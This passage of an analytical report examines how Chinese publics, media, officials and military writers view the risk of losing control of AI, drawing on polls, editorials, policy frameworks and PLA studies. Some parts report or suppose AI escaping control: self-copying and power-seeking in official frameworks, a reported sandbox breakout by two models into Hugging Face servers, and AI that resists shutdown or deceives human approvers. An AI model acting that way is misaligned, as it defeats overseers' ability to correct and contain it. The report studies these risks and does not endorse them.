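Claims about Chinese attitudes more often rest on polls of the general public, which cover far more people but ask vaguer questions. The largest recent one is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne study funded by the university and the accounting firm KPMG. It surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, about 1,000 per country on average. Fieldwork began in November 2024, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. In China, 69 per cent of respondents said the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent in the United States.

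This large difference reflects how people weigh AI's benefits against its harms overall, not how many of them fear a catastrophe. Someone who finds AI useful at work and has never heard of superintelligence will say the benefits are greater, but so might someone who sees a small chance of extinction and a large chance of curing most diseases. Among the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, 68 per cent considered good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to something as bad as extinction.

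The 2021 Chinese survey shows the same combination. Of its respondents, 77 per cent wanted strong AI and 68 per cent thought it posed an existential risk, so at least 45 per cent must have held both views, assuming everybody answered both questions. An outsider who knew only the first figure would have thought these people were optimistic about AI and not worried about the risk.

The KPMG study's Chinese results don't support a simple conclusion either. In the two-page summary for China (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025), only 10 per cent of respondents thought the risks outweighed the benefits, but 67 per cent were concerned about negative outcomes. The higher figure doesn't measure fear of catastrophe either. The concerns Gillespie and colleagues emphasise worldwide are everyday ones such as cybersecurity, privacy, misinformation and lost jobs, and someone who worries about all of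 these may never have considered whether people could lose control of AI.

Many people who are optimistic about AI also want the government to regulate it. Among the students at Tsinghua and Peking University, 80 per cent thought AI would do more good than harm, and 85 per cent wanted the Chinese government to regulate it. In the KPMG study, 63 per cent of Chinese respondents thought regulation was necessary, although 69 per cent considered existing safeguards sufficient. People who hold the latter view have little reason to press Beijing for more.

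### How freely people can answer

In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Wang (2026) warns against taking the comparison of 69 and 35 per cent at face value. Chinese censors have removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", or predicted that AI would lower the quality of creative work. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and later warned about a national digital identity system. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account.

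Censorship can affect a survey in two ways. Respondents who dislike AI may tell the interviewer that they like it, which is called preference falsification, and people who have read almost nothing critical of AI may sincerely think well of it. A guarantee of anonymity helps with the first problem but not the second, because those respondents have no hidden opinion to reveal. Wang is mainly concerned with the information people receive and with the lack of independent organisations that could turn private complaints into public pressure. Complaints about scams and lost jobs still appear online, but there are few groups to take them up. The lack of an anti-AI movement in China is therefore weak evidence that people are content.

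However, the examples of censorship in Wang's article concern surveillance, industrial policy and the effects of AI on culture, and none concerns rogue AI or human extinction. These examples and the Chinese coverage of Western essays suggest that a respondent in Beijing risks more by objecting to facial recognition than by admitting to a fear of superintelligence, a subject that official documents now discuss. Political pressure may therefore inflate general approval of AI while hiding little concern about loss of control.

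The student survey offers a rough check. Corvino and Li recruited through online forums open only to current students and paid each respondent up to 20 yuan through WeChat. The survey was anonymous, but participants had to submit their WeChat IDs for payment, which might have made some of them cautious. Even so, surveillance or loss of privacy received the most first-choice votes of any AI risk, at 27 per cent. The question did not mention the Chinese state, and students could have been thinking of technology companies, but the result suggests that they did not avoid every awkward subject. Corvino and Li were more doubtful about the strong support for regulation and for cooperation with America, because both match the government's preferences.

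Researchers can reduce the pressure by asking indirectly. In a list experiment, half of the respondents see several harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same list plus one sensitive statement, such as "The government is developing AI too fast." The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates how many people agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to admit it. By also asking a third group about the statement directly, researchers can estimate how many people conceal their view. The surveys described here all asked direct questions, so they provide no such estimate for opinions about AI.

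The pressure also changes with official policy. When Zeng's colleagues asked about a pause in 2023, the open letter was a week old and respondents split almost evenly. The Foreign Ministry has since opposed a slowdown. If a new poll found less support for a pause, some respondents might have changed their minds and others might have become more careful about what they say. A question about the likelihood of losing control of AI would be easier to interpret, because Beijing has not told people that this fear is wrong.

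### Are the dialogue participants more worried than their colleagues?

"More worried" can mean that the participants think a catastrophe is more likely or that they give the danger higher priority. They almost certainly give it higher priority, since very few researchers worldwide name existential risk as their greatest worry, and the policy experts Sheehan questioned put jobs and misinformation well ahead of it. But people who sign statements about catastrophic risk would stand out in this way in any country, as Yoshua Bengio does among Canadian computer scientists and Andrew Yao does among Chinese ones.

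The surveys support the view that dialogue participants give catastrophic risk unusual priority, but it is not clear whether they also consider a catastrophe more likely than other Chinese researchers do. The joint statements contain no probabilities, and nobody has put the same question to the signatories and to a random sample of Chinese researchers. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9 per cent for extinction, against 5 per cent for those who had thought about it little. A similar gap in China would not be surprising, though it could arise because worried people think about the subject more. However, most respondents to the 2021 survey, including most of the distinguished scientists, already saw an existential risk in strong AI. The surveys of researchers are also old for this field, as the last one closed in July 2024.

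## How do Chinese media and official institutions discuss the risk?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on AI risk. Chinese officials, editors and commentators replied that month without an invitation from any dialogue organiser. They did not need to speak English, travel abroad or know Yoshua Bengio to respond to Amodei's case for pacing, so their replies avoid much of the selection behind the IDAIS statements. But state media still chose which experts to quote, and censors could remove what they disliked.

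In the essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that he thought a Chinese lead would put America and everyone else in "grave danger". He wanted action against Chinese "distillation", which means training a model on the output of someone else's model.

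### The official reply

Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded on 14 September, telling reporters that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI. The Global Times, a nationalistic state newspaper, granted that the essay looked like a "voice of reason" but called it a "Cold War script" because of its provisions for containing China.

*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) summarises the editorials that followed in the Global Times and in China Daily, a state newspaper for foreign readers. Both newspapers attacked the order of Amodei's plan, in which America would first hold Chinese companies back and then use its lead to build a global safety regime. They saw this as a way to exclude China from making the rules. They also accused American companies of smearing China for their own ends, such as stricter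 export controls and regulations that would keep out smaller American rivals.

Two days after Guo spoke, the Global Times published Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, which gave the views of three "Chinese experts". One of them, Ma Jihua, said that no American company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Ma is a telecoms specialist, and the other two work at institutes concerned with international trade. The newspaper had picked people likely to see the essay as a tactic in commercial competition. Their views no more represent Chinese experts in general than the views of three IDAIS signatories represent Chinese scientists in general.

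The Global Times had treated the danger itself differently a few days earlier. On 10 September it relayed a report by the American news site Axios that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The article, translated in Cowhig (2026), *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, did not attack the researchers or their employer. Both occasions involved the same company and the same danger, but Amodei had added demands about China. Even on 14 September the newspaper did not deny the danger. It said in Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, that crowning a winner would clearly not make shared AI risks any less real.

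Sheehan and Zhuang reach a similar conclusion from the editorials. They think the Party will always answer an attack on itself before it considers any policy proposal attached to it. They also point out that Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had said in June and July that safety might require a slowdown. Some mainstream Chinese media covered those statements, but no official body reacted.

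This explains why the reply was so harsh. It doesn't show that Beijing would accept pacing if Amodei dropped his chip demands, since officials may have kept quiet in July only because they did not take the idea seriously. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, argues that Beijing wants an equal say in setting standards. Both views leave open whether China would support a slowdown it had helped design.

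### Sceptics outside the government

Sheehan and Zhuang's main finding is that much of China's technology and policy community, outside the foreign ministry and the state newspapers, was sceptical of the proposal but did not reject it. They write that the community's doubts resembled those of Americans.

Readers can check the coverage in Chinese technology and business media. Much of it was factual, recording which executives supported pacing and describing the different camps. Some sceptics questioned Amodei's motives, and others doubted that the plan could work. The more hopeful evidence comes from private conversations, in which some influential members of the AI policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and interest in pacing as one response.

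Those conversations again raise the problem of who talks to foreigners, since the speakers were willing to discuss a sensitive proposal with a researcher from an American think tank, probably after the ministry had condemned it. But Sheehan's contacts have not always told him what worried Americans would like to hear. Early in 2026, the insiders who ranked risks for him placed catastrophe far below jobs and misinformation. If his contacts were more worried by November, the summer's incidents with American models may have changed their minds, or he may have spoken to different people.

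A few published articles are sceptical of the risk without rejecting it. On 11 September the technology site Huxiu republished an essay from the social media platform WeChat, *迎接被深度“去权”的未来* (2026) ("Welcoming a future of deep disempowerment"). Its author, who writes as Budongjing, discussed an Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI had a greater than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within ten years. Budongjing called the figure a personal forecast and said Silicon Valley has a motive to present itself as the only guardian of a dangerous technology. But Budongjing added that the threat had become hard to dismiss as outsiders' science fiction, because the people raising the alarm this time build the models.

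Yu Yongjie was more relaxed in a 2026 Beijing Youth Daily article, *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人* ("The people to fear are those holding the 'lethal weapon'"), arguing that only people, never technology, have brought disaster on humanity. Yu thought Westerners fear AI because they expect that no one will be able to restrain whoever controls it, while Chinese people worry less because they trust the state to correct any force that threatens society's basic welfare. Yu still declined to call the Western anxiety groundless.

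The New York Times found the same confidence in Beijing that if an AI went rogue, the authorities could shut it down, black out the internet and arrest those responsible. Lily Kuo's article, which the Singaporean press carried as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), reported that the doomsday warnings feel remote and Western to many Chinese people.

The off switch may be a good answer to reckless companies, but it would work poorly against loss of control, because an AI that had copied itself to servers abroad would survive a blackout in China. The Chinese government's advisers describe that possibility in the official AI safety framework, so popular trust in the off switch isn't a reliable guide to what officials believe.

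### What technology media pass on and what they cut

Amodei had a much kinder reception in China in January 2026, when he published an earlier essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". The WeChat account AI Era summarised it the next day in a very urgent tone and called him "gentle and elegant". In that essay, too, Amodei treated the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat and supported export controls.

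The difference is partly due to what editors removed. AI Frontiers studied 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI. Competition between the United States and China is central to all four essays, but only 43 per cent of the articles and posts mentioned it. The share was 60 per cent for "AI 2027", a scenario about a race to superintelligence, and 18 per cent for Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology". Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news service, translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party. The translation kept his general argument that authoritarian governments might misuse AI.

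In September the state newspapers did the reverse and focused on what he had written about China. A Chinese reader who followed only the technology press in January and only the Global Times in September would have come away with very different impressions of him.

Nobody seems to have ordered the January cuts. The original essays were freely available in China and some outlets openly discussed the passages about China, so the study attributes the omissions mostly to individual writers and editors. Fear of the censors is the obvious motive. Editors may also have thought their readers cared more about new technology than about geopolitics.

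The study found that 85 per cent of the articles took no position on the essays. It describes this as serious and sympathetic engagement, but an editor may summarise a frightening essay because it attracts clicks. Some readers did respond strongly. One user of the question-and-answer site Zhihu compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in the back of a car whose front is already over the cliff. Six of the items passed 100,000 views, and most had between 1,000 and 100,000. That is a small audience for China, though it may include many people who work on AI.

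The study, published in May, found no coherent state-led narrative about advanced AI. State newspapers have since developed a clear line on pacing, but others still write about catastrophe. On 10 September the news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) ("OpenAI's chief scientist sounds the alarm"), gave a long and sympathetic account of an essay by Jakub Pachocki and wrote that humans may well be losing their understanding and control of AI. The portal ifeng, which carried that article, published another a week later, three days after Guo's press conference. In *别只问AI会不会毁灭人类* (2026) ("Don't only ask whether AI will destroy humanity"), a commentator called Guanchao argued that both accelerationists and doomsayers wrongly picture AI as an enemy or a beast to be tamed. Guanchao feared that people would keep signing decisions that machines had in effect already made, and that the ability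 to refuse would disappear before anyone noticed.

Articles like these show that a Chinese editor could still publish the concern in September 2026, but not how much of the Chinese press shares it.

### Official wording since 2021

Party and government texts on the risk have become more specific over five years. The table's source for the texts from September 2024 to July 2026 is a Reuters timeline published in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The sources for the last two texts are Lee and jacquesthibs.

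| Date | Text | Wording on control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Ethical norms from the science ministry's expert committee | AI must always stay under human control |
| October 2023 | Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative | AI must always remain under human control |
| July 2024 | Decision of the Party's Third Plenum | A system to oversee AI *anquan*, in a passage on public safety |
| September 2024 | AI safety framework, under the internet regulator's guidance | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control |
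| September 2025 | Second version of the framework | The same danger after a sudden "leap" in intelligence, and a new principle of "preventing loss of control" |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents from the internet regulator and other bodies | "Operational loss of control" among the security risks |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference | AI should "always remain under human control" |
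| September 2026 | Third version of the framework | Loss of control, and biological risks from AI |
| November 2026 | Article in *Qiushi* | AI with goals at odds with human expectations could threaten human survival |

The plenum decision matters mainly because of its rank. A specialist told the China Media Project that no earlier policy document of that rank had directly mentioned AI safety in the sense of public safety, though it was unclear what the oversight system would look like.

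The detailed scenario first appeared in the 2024 framework, but scientists had already raised parts of it. Six months earlier, in Beijing, the IDAIS signatories had proposed red lines against AI that copies itself or seeks power. Their list did not include self-awareness, but Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun had warned of machines with "autonomous consciousness" in the 2021 paper they co-signed. The framework's drafters may have taken the ideas from the dialogues, Chinese engineering or Western papers that both groups had read. In any case, an analyst shouldn't treat the framework as wholly independent confirmation of what Yao and Zeng say abroad.

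The phrase "loss of control" also covers very different things. In the 2026 guidelines on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), it appears alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. Developers must be able to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. These are sensible rules for ordinary faults, such as a program that might delete the wrong files. Someone who counts every official mention of "loss of control" as a fear of human extinction will greatly overestimate that fear.

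Chinese regulators sometimes include threats to human survival when they discuss AI risk. According to an expert interpretation published on the regulator's website, the new principle in the 2025 framework was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development. China has not proposed anything like the independent monitors that Anthropic wants inside AI companies, but its standards let developers commission outside safety assessments. In August 2026 the Foreign Ministry's senior official for AI, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research on a broader AI law.

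### What each institution worries about first

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on 13 September 2026 that listed six kinds of AI risk. Lee describes it as an unusually comprehensive public account from China's security apparatus. Chen began with political security. He feared that hostile forces would use fake audio, fake video and automated accounts to divide Chinese society, and that a convincing forgery involving a senior leader could set off unrest. He wanted stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring of risks and more domestic technology, but he did not propose slowing AI down.

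Foreign readers' impressions of this essay depend heavily on which of Chen's risks an editor selects. *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (The News International, 2026) led with the threat to Party rule, whereas *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) discussed political, economic and social stability. Reuters chose Chen's warning that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, could endanger China's critical infrastructure. This warning resembles the IDAIS statement from London on AI-assisted cyberattacks, but Chen was worried about American technology, while the signatories were worried about non-state attackers.

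The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, is concerned with both controlling information and preventing loss of control over AI, which foreigners often treat as alternatives. Most of its AI work is about information, such as enforcing content rules, registering algorithms and requiring labels on synthetic media. It also supervises the standards body that wrote the safety framework. The framework is guidance rather than law, but an agency with real power over Chinese companies has publicly backed its warnings of AI escaping control. The News International portrayed the framework's third version as quietly accompanying Beijing's rejection of pacing. However, Lee links to a Chinese news report about that version from 1 September, so the regulator had finished it before Amodei published his essay.

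The industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, mainly want people to use AI. The government's "AI+" initiative aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and new-generation smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Local officials have their own reasons to build data centres and show off results. The emphasis on use dates back to when Chinese leaders, according to Carnegie Endowment's *China’s AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), thought of AI mainly as a set of applications, such as speech recognition and surveillance cameras, rather than as a technology that might transform everything.

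The push for AI adoption has critics in China, but most are not worried about losing control of AI. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, found a growing number of skeptics in the media, policy institutes and universities. They complained of uncoordinated deployment, exaggerated promises and lost jobs, and raised more general concerns about safety. A scientist who warns of superintelligence therefore competes for officials' attention with both enthusiasts and colleagues who think AI is overrated.

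### How much authority do the worried scientists have?

Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation that studies technological competition. Lee thinks Americans argue about safety and speed, whereas the main tension in China is between speed and control, meaning the Party's command over information and society. The security ministry and the internet regulator favour control, while the planning and industry ministries favour speed. The people most concerned about frontier risk are in the Shanghai AI Laboratory, universities and, to some degree, the science ministry. They appear to have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

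In *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* ("Xi's great fear of AI"), Puel (2026) also argues that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control.

Lee relies mostly on published texts and the known duties of ministries, so the argument does not depend on anyone's private assurances. The argument also fits the absence of serving ministry officials from the IDAIS lists. AI adoption has an advantage inside any bureaucracy, because officials can report how many factories use AI but not a catastrophe they prevented.

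Lee is less convincing in treating concern about frontier risk as confined to a separate community. By Lee's account, the internet regulator is one of the strong institutions, and its framework includes loss of control. Lee also admits that the boundaries between the camps are blurred and that all answer to the same Party leadership. A worried scientist might achieve more by persuading one official at the regulator than by building up a weak science ministry.

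The *Qiushi* article of 16 November, published seven weeks after Lee's essay, is the best evidence against Lee's argument. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan judged that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk. *Qiushi* belongs to neither of Lee's two camps, so its warning suggests that the idea has somehow reached the centre of the Party.

It was less of a break than it seemed to many English readers, because *Qiushi*'s website had carried much of the argument in July. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a writer called Zhong Yan began by saying that what humanity had long feared had finally happened. Zhong explained Nick Bostrom's thought experiment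 about an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips, and quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of complete loss of control. Zhong also gave the AI scientist Yann LeCun's sceptical view, but concluded that more and more people considered the risk real.

Zhong then concluded, in a way that suited Beijing, that China should govern AI faster rather than refuse to develop it, and that the accident proved America paid too little attention to safety. The People's Daily used the same incident in August to praise Chinese technology. Meng Fanzhe, in *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (2026) ("Riding the fine horse of AI well"), pointed out that engineers at Hugging Face had turned to an open Chinese model to analyse the break-in because the safeguards on closed models hindered their work. Official writers can evidently take loss of control seriously while also using it to promote China.

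Other articles on *Qiushi*'s site take a different view. A June essay by Yang Jianlei, part of *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI becomes, the more we need what?"), described AI as a tool of production and listed the fear that machines will replace people among the popular confusions. A staff commentary published on 19 July, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) ("Let the fine horse of AI run both fast and steadily"), explained Xi's speech at the World AI Conference and gave biased algorithms, information bubbles and the abuse of data as its examples of risk. A researcher could quote any of these articles as the view of the Party's theoretical journal. The November warning carries more weight because it appeared under the journal's own name, but it is one of several articles that disagree.

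Many of the summer's articles also responded to Xi, who had asked in his July speech how people should live with machines that begin to think. In August, Tang Shiqi, dean of international studies at Peking University, addressed this question in the journal *Qunzhong*, in *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (2026) ("Answering the questions that AI poses to our times"). Tang asked whether humans could possibly keep their place above something cleverer than themselves, and expected the relationship to be complex and dangerous until people treated one another better. He is not a regular at the AI dialogues, and his unease seems genuine. Still, an article that responds to Xi's question is weaker evidence of spontaneous concern than one that raises the subject unprompted.

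Dialogue participants also appear in the Party press. On 9 January the People's Daily printed a conversation about superintelligence between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the whole world is paying attention to superintelligence"). A foreigner who turned to the newspaper to check what Zeng had said abroad would have found Zeng himself quoted there, so it would not have been an independent check. Appearing in the paper is evidence that he has influence, but influence over its readers does not give him authority over ministries.

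Lee's ranking still holds for now, despite the *Qiushi* article. The article makes it hard to argue that the Party's leading institutions ignore the danger, and it gives worried officials a respectable text to quote. But it does not call for a slowdown, and some readers take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. Much stronger evidence against Lee's ranking would be a ministry lowering an adoption target or holding back a powerful model because of concern about loss of control.

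### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two presidents discussed AI at three meetings in 2026, another test of how much the concern affects policy. They agreed to cooperate on AI "guardrails" during Trump's visit to China in May, and Wang counts this agreement among the trip's few concrete results.

Trump and Xi met again in Washington in late September, less than two weeks after Guo's rebuke, and agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence that was to meet by November. Before the talks, Trump had written of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same. Xi spoke of preventing the misuse of AI and keeping it under human control. Lee asks whose control Xi meant, because the phrase could refer to humanity's control over machines or the Party's control over everything else.

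The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the *Qiushi* article. Party editors may have published the warning to prepare officials for an agreement, which would make it more than the journal's own opinion, but the timing could also be a coincidence. Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's published record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, so what Xi accepted is known mainly from the Americans.

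## What do Chinese military writers say about losing control of AI?

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), would have to carry out any Chinese promise to keep humans in charge of military AI, but people who follow the AI safety dialogues hear almost nothing from it. No IDAIS signatory from 2023 to 2025 had a listed military post. A serving officer has little reason to take part, because foreigners would ask about weapons he isn't allowed to discuss, and his signature on a set of red lines could look like a commitment by the PLA.

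Officers and defence engineers write a great deal for one another. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that Chinese strategists and defence academics have published thousands of commentaries, reports and journal articles on military AI, mostly in Chinese. The PLA's National Defence University publishes a textbook on strategy, whose 2020 edition covers military AI, and the government issues white papers. These official texts can be selective. The government's arms control white paper mentioned the risk of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, but Concordia AI points out that it did not address AI's part in other weapons of mass destruction or in cyberattacks.

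Much of this writing concerns "intelligentization" (智能化), the PLA's aim of building AI and related technologies into warfare. Chinese doctrine treats it as the last of three overlapping stages of modernisation. The first two are acquiring modern machines and connecting them through information technology. In 2017, Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up intelligentization. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi called it a "rare opportunity" to overtake rivals. But the PLA has published no official guidance on how it would fight such a war, and Bresnick thinks the definitions are purposely vague. Authors can therefore criticise the programme's progress much more safely than its aim.

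### What researchers have read

Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) draws on a wide range of Chinese news reports, official plans and academic articles. Later researchers have mostly used defined samples, so readers can judge what each study was likely to miss.

Bresnick searched China's main academic database for articles whose titles or abstracts combined AI with terms such as "weapon" or "deterrence". He read 130 relevant articles in full, then focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Of these, 20 came from people at PLA institutions, 16 from the defence industry and 12 from civilian universities. The rest listed other affiliations or none.

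*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) draws on the PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the commission that commands China's armed forces. Takagi, a colonel in the Japanese army, avoided having to choose articles by reading every piece on military theory that the newspaper printed in 2023. More than a third of these pieces dealt with military AI.

In the newest of these studies, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research institute, reviewed PLA-linked publications and public statements by senior officers to assess where the PLA's AI programme is heading and what difficulties it faces. Purchasing records are another kind of evidence, and CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) links to a study of thousands of the PLA's published requests for AI-related bids. If officers worry about controlling AI, some of that worry should appear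 in what they ask suppliers to build and test.

| Study | Material | Date of material | How chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bresnick | 130 journal articles, 59 of them analysed closely | 2020–2022 | Keyword search, then articles that discuss obstacles |
| Takagi | About 370 newspaper articles, 132 of them on military AI | 2023 | Every PLA Daily article on military theory |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles from 16 publications | January 2024 – July 2025 | Publications with PLA ties |
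| CSET | Thousands of purchase requests | 2023–2024 | Requests the PLA published openly |

Bresnick's method favours worried authors. Six of his seven pairs of search terms concern deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability (the absence of strong incentives to strike first), so he was likely to find people who think about nuclear crises. He then set aside the 71 articles that mentioned no obstacles. This made sense for learning what holds the PLA back, but it makes the remaining 59 a poor guide to typical Chinese military opinion. He also did not search for AGI or loss of control, and his articles date almost entirely from before ChatGPT, when an author could reasonably describe AI as suited only to narrow tasks.

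### Unreliable weapons and runaway wars

The writers Bresnick read say that nobody can explain military AI's decisions, that it breaks down in unfamiliar conditions, and that an enemy could corrupt its training data or take over the system. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy also wrote that the PLA still keeps some of its data on paper, and others pointed out that China has not fought a war in over four decades and so has little combat data to train AI.

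Most of the scholars he cites also expect AI and other new technologies to make the balance between great powers less stable. Countries might strike first or build up arms faster, and leaders might find it harder to stop a conflict from growing. In CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, Bresnick describes a fear of "rapid, uncontrollable, and potentially catastrophic" escalation, possibly to nuclear war. "Uncontrollable" here describes the escalation, though an English reader might mistake this for the fear in the IDAIS statements. The AI could be working as designed, but too fast for either government to step in.

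A rough way to tell the fears apart is to ask whether people could still switch the AI off. They could ground a drone that mistakes a bus for a tank, or disconnect an early-warning system that hackers have fooled, though perhaps too late to prevent a disaster. They may be unable to stop an AI that resists shutdown or hides what it is doing. The first kind of failure could still kill millions of people if it started a nuclear war, so it is also a catastrophic AI risk. But someone who fears it won't necessarily support research into deceptive AI or a limit on how capable AI may become.

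Bresnick found little about AI escaping control. His table lists 20 examples of worries about trustworthiness. Eight concern explainability and two concern controllability. One of the two is that the PLA should restrict military AI because it may be hard to control. The other is that humans may not be able to fully control AI systems, which could endanger society. This entry comes closest to what Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio warn about. The table shows that the idea of losing control of AI appeared in Chinese defence journals before the first IDAIS meeting, but because it only gives examples, it does not show how often each worry came up.

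The newspaper articles Takagi reviewed contain more explicit warnings. Authors in the PLA Daily wrote that unmanned weapons might slip out of control and act against their operators' intentions, or kill innocent people indiscriminately. One article blamed flaws in design and manufacture and advised against removing weapons completely from human control. Others recommended keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve what the machine does. This is a good remedy for a faulty weapon but a poor one if an AI can deceive the person approving its actions. Takagi counts the articles on each military use of AI, including 40 on decision-making and 27 on unmanned weapons, but does not count those that warn of danger.

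The same newspaper printed much bolder predictions. In one account, AI would first advise commanders, then write whole operational plans, and finally dominate decisions on the battlefield. Part of the argument for that last stage was that AI already outscored most people in American law and biology exams, so it might surpass most commanders too. Other authors insisted that humans would always decide wars, but this is an old principle of Chinese communist military thought and may be weak evidence of how they rate the technology.

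In Takagi's summary, PLA writers imagine AI that upgrades itself at high speed and fights in ways that existing theories of war can't explain. This is especially far from the IDAIS red line against self-improving AI. The PLA Daily lists self-improvement among the reasons to expect a new form of warfare, which it says a first-class army should design before its enemies do.

### Is anyone in the PLA arguing for restraint?

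Lee judges that China's public military doctrine shows little sign of a group that favors restraint. This seems at first to conflict with Bresnick, who reports that many Chinese experts have misgivings about using AI they can't trust, contrary to some American accounts. Takagi also concludes that the PLA is deeply aware of the dangers.

The disagreement mostly disappears once one looks at what the worried writers recommend. They want better data, stronger cyber defences, common technical standards and more testing, all of which would help the PLA field AI sooner or with more confidence. Bresnick says they appear to favour developing the weapons despite the risks, because success would give China its best chance of winning a future war. He found at least one expert who explicitly urged caution in applying military AI, but reports no campaign to limit it.

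Lee's judgement therefore describes the published record fairly, but it is weaker evidence of what officers think, since an officer who wanted to hold back a weapon would presumably say so in a classified memo. The Party also has its own reason for caution. It has always insisted that the army obey it, and it could object to an AI that makes its own decisions in battle for the same reason it objects to a disobedient general. That concern might produce strict rules about who commands the machines even if nobody in the PLA had read about superintelligence.

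People can also worry about losing control of AI and still treat it as a low priority. Concordia AI reports that a major state-affiliated think tank has acknowledged that people could lose control of AGI, but ranked the danger as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. A military planner preparing for a possible war over Taiwan could accept the same reasoning.

### Promises to keep humans in control

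China's leaders have twice associated themselves with human control of weapons in meetings with American presidents. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting, so Xi almost certainly accepted it.

The Lima statement was a political commitment without a treaty or inspections, and Biden left office two months later. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Yuan (2026), in a policy brief on Chinese thinking about AI and nuclear weapons, discusses a wider range of uses, including nuclear command and communications. Either country could keep its promise while relying on AI to detect incoming missiles and recommend a response. Some of the writers Bresnick cites worried about this reliance because nobody can fully explain why such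 a system has raised an alarm.

The evidence for the second promise, from Shenzhen in November 2026, is thinner because it rests on an interview that Scott Bessent, Trump's treasury secretary, gave to CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing two different rules. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second rule would allow a drone to choose its own target in a minor attack, which the first would forbid.

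Bessent called the technology "SI", for "super intelligence". This is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, though a reader of the safety literature would take it literally. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed on the term in September. Much of the "superintelligence" dialogue they set up that month may therefore be about ordinary AI.

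*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work. "Involved" is a weak word, because it covers a commander who has ten seconds to approve a machine's plan. The writers Bresnick studied already worry about automation bias, the habit of trusting a computer's advice without checking it. If AI comes to dominate the PLA's battlefield decisions, as some PLA writers predict, a human could still give the final approval and Beijing could say that it had kept its word.

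Both promises limit what people may hand over to machines. They would do little to stop an AI that took control without permission, though fewer machines with direct access to weapons would leave it fewer ways to do harm.

### What can retired officers add?

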